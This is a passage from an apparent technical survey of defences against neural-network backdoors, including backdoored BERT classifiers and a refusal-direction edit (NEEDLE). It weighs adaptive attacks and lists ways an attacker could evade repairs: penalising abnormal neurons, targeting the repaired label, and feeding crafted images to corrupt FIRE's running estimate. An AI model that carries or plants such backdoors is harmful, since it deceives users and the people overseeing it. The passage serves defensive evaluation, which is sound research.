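In the second test, the backdoor worked only on images from one chosen class, so it depended partly on that class's ordinary features. Across five pairs of source and target classes, it succeeded about 98% of the time before the defence and at most 4.40% afterwards.

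This is encouraging for patches, but results for MMAC suggest that subtler triggers could behave differently. Wang and colleagues compared backdoors that work on one source class with backdoors that work on every class except the target. For BadNets, attack success after MMAC was similar, at 2.8% with one source class and 2.2% with all. It was higher with one source class than with all for a blended patch (16.4% and 4.0%) and for the chessboard (58.0% and 26.2%), although the chessboard results varied greatly between networks. Cheng and colleagues did not combine a single source class with a faint trigger.

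The third test trained the network to respond to an exact picture of a yellow flower and ignore noisy copies of it, because recognising such a specific trigger might use neurons that also process ordinary images. UNIT reduced attack success from 100% to about 1% at all five noise levels. At the lowest level, however, the network had not learned to ignore noisy copies, which still activated the backdoor 99.98% of the time, so this setting added little to an ordinary BadNets test. The other four levels are more informative because noisy copies activated the backdoor at most 6.84% of the time.

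Adap-Blend, which predates UNIT, did better against it than any of these attacks. Adap-Blend's success rate rose from 15.03% to 47.64% when the defender had 500 clean images instead of 2,500. Because these adaptive attacks did worse than an existing one, their results are a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

### How resistant is BadActs?

Yi and colleagues used a similar penalty against BadActs, which clips a text classifier's activations from above and below. They trained BERT on the film reviews in SST-2 and penalised the distance between the activations of clean and triggered texts. The next table compares the ordinary and adaptive attacks after clipping, in percent. SST-2 has two classes, so attack success is 100% minus poisoned accuracy.

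| Trigger | Poisoned accuracy, ordinary | Poisoned accuracy, adaptive | Attack success, adaptive | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 81.14 | 75.00 | 25.00 | 86.16 | 85.12 |
| Inserted sentence | 68.75 | 67.32 | 32.68 | 83.31 | 83.53 |
| Biblical style | 46.27 | 38.38 | 61.62 | 83.80 | 82.81 |
| Sentence structure | 57.24 | 43.64 | 56.36 | 81.88 | 77.32 |

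Yi and colleagues call BadActs "resistant" to this attack because poisoned accuracy fell only moderately. They found that the penalty greatly reduced the overall distance between triggered and clean texts, but some neurons stayed far outside their clean range, so BadActs could still clip them. They conclude that an attacker would find it hard to make the whole activation space look clean.

The explanation is plausible, but it covers only where this one attack fell short. This attack's penalty, like the one in the UNIT test, acts on the total distance, so training can reduce that total substantially while leaving a few neurons abnormal. An attacker who knows that BadActs clips individual neurons would penalise abnormal neurons more heavily.

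"Resistant" is also too strong a word for the results on style and syntax triggers. BadActs recovered fewer than half of the style texts even before the attacker adapted. Afterwards, it recovered fewer than half of the texts with either trigger, which is worse than choosing between the two labels at random. The results for word and sentence triggers support the claim better, with losses of 6.14 and 1.43 points respectively.

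The experiment used one dataset and one penalty weight, 250, which Yi and colleagues chose to be large enough to reduce the distance thoroughly. The weight that brings activations closest together may not be the one that helps the backdoor most, and a very large penalty can weaken the backdoor itself. The ordinary style attack succeeded 89.91% of the time with no defence, but Yi and colleagues give no undefended success rates for the adaptive networks. If the penalty weakened these backdoors, some of the poisoned accuracy in the table would come from failed attacks rather than from the repair.

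The test also left out the detector. The penalty makes triggered texts look more normal, so the detector might miss more of them, and the complete defence could do worse than the table shows. But BadActs was already weaker on SST-2 than on most of the other datasets, so it might keep higher poisoned accuracy on those.

### Repairs without an adaptive test

Zhu and colleagues did not build an attack against the class-conditional neural polarizer, the filter that adjusts its correction to the class the network first predicts. Their closest test used Adap-Blend, a difficult attack whose designers did not know about the filter. With no defence, Adap-Blend succeeded 79.31% of the time on GTSRB and 83.04% on Tiny ImageNet. The attention variant of the filter reduced both figures to 0.00%, while retraining with FT-SAM left attack success at 89.73% on Tiny ImageNet.

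The proven bound on attack success may be more useful against this attacker, because it depends on the worst possible image changes of limited size and not on how the attacker trained the network. It holds only if the trigger is within the size limit ρ and the original network assigns every triggered image to the target class. The attacker can get around the first condition by using a larger trigger, and the second by targeting the filtered network's output label instead of the original network's.

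A defender also needs to know how often the worst possible changes succeed, and a search can only give a lower bound on that rate. If one search finds changes that move 2% of images into the target class, a better search may find them for 20%. Zhu and colleagues use five search steps per image during training. An adaptive test should use many more steps and several random starting points, because the attacker may have trained the network to make such changes hard to find.

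Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a simplified classifier, each class has a linear filter that makes the network's prediction uncorrelated with whether a trigger is present. The proof assumes that the trigger does not completely overwrite the image's features. An attacker could try to design a trigger that does, and even when the assumption holds, training on substitutes may not find the right filter.

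Ahlers and colleagues report no adaptive test in their February 2026 paper on FIRE, and Kim and colleagues report none in the main text of their paper on NEEDLE. The important case for FIRE is a network trained so that the displacement differs between inputs at every layer where FIRE might subtract it. For NEEDLE, it is a backdoor direction that overlaps heavily with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The highest average overlap in NEEDLE's experiments, 0.86, makes the edit roughly twice as large as it would be with no overlap. An overlap of 0.95 would make it about 3.2 times as large, with more risk of damaging ordinary behaviour.

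### What a convincing test contains

A convincing adaptive test has six parts:

1. State what the attacker knows and controls. This includes the training process, the defence's code and settings, and the clean reference set. It helps to test more than one level of knowledge, because an attacker who has the defender's exact clean images is stronger than most real ones.
2. Aim the attack at what the defence does. The most direct way is to optimise the label that comes out after the repair. If a step such as FIRE's stopping rule gives no useful gradient, the tester needs a smooth approximation of it.
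3. Vary the strength of the attack, starting from zero, and report the defence's worst result. MMDF's worst result came at β = 5, so a test at β = 10 alone would have missed it.
4. Show at every strength that the backdoor still works with no defence.
5. Report the attacker's clean accuracy before the defence, next to that of a similar network without a backdoor. This shows how much he must give up, and whether a user could notice.
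6. Run any detector or trigger inversion together with the repair. An attacker who halves the detection rate also halves the number of inputs that get repaired, even if the repair itself works as well as before.

The usual measurements still apply, including poisoned accuracy and repeated runs. The table compares the main adaptive tests by these standards.

| | MMAC and MMDF | UNIT, first test | BadActs |
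|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker penalises | Activations above the defender's bounds | Average difference from clean activations | Total distance from clean activations |
| Penalty weights above zero | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Undefended attack success | 100% | 100% | Not given |
| Attacker's largest loss of clean accuracy | About 14 points | 1.4 points | Not given |
| Includes a detector | MMDF does | UNIT has none | No |
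| Gives poisoned accuracy | No | No | Yes |
| Highest attack success after repair | 53.1% for MMAC, 5.6% for MMDF | 1.0% | 61.6% |

The last row can't be used to rank the defences, because MMAC's high figure comes from an attack aimed at its bounds, while the attack behind UNIT's low figure did not target UNIT's bounds. A defence can look worse because its developers tested it harder. By these standards, the MMAC test is the most convincing of the three, even though it shows that clipping alone can fail.

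When an adaptive attack has no effect, the tester should find out why before calling the defence robust. The tester can plot how many neurons exceed their bounds as the penalty grows. If that number barely changes, the attack has not tested the defence, and the tester should try a different objective.

### Inputs that distort a running estimate

FIRE keeps learning from flagged images after deployment, so an attacker can try to influence the correction by sending unusual images that the detector will flag. FIRE also needs to be tested against this attack.

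If the n-th flagged image differs from the average of the earlier ones by a vector v, the running average moves by v/n. FIRE's estimate of the trigger direction moves by λv/n to v/n, depending on how much of the unusual content remains after blurring. With the default λ of 0.5, a tenth image that is 20 units from the average shifts the estimate by 1 to 2 units. If the true displacement is 3 units long, that is an error of one third to two thirds of its length.

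Deeper layers are more vulnerable because fewer flagged images reach them. If the unusual image is only the fourth to reach a layer, it shifts the estimate there by 2.5 to 5 units, which may be more than the displacement itself.

The effect of one image fades as more arrive, but an attacker can keep sending unusual images. If images with the same shift v make up a share q of the stream, the error settles between λqv and qv. The ordinary clean images that Ahlers and colleagues mixed into their streams mainly shorten the estimated direction, but images chosen to be unusual can also turn it towards features unrelated to the trigger.

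A defender can test for this by adding unusual flagged images at different points in a stream and in different proportions. She should then measure poisoned accuracy on the triggered images that follow and clean accuracy on images flagged by mistake. Limiting how far one image can move the average, or using the median of recent images, should reduce the damage. She should test these safeguards too, since an attacker can adapt to them. BNA, clipping and the neural polarizer avoid this problem because the defender fits their corrections before deployment, so images sent later can't change them.
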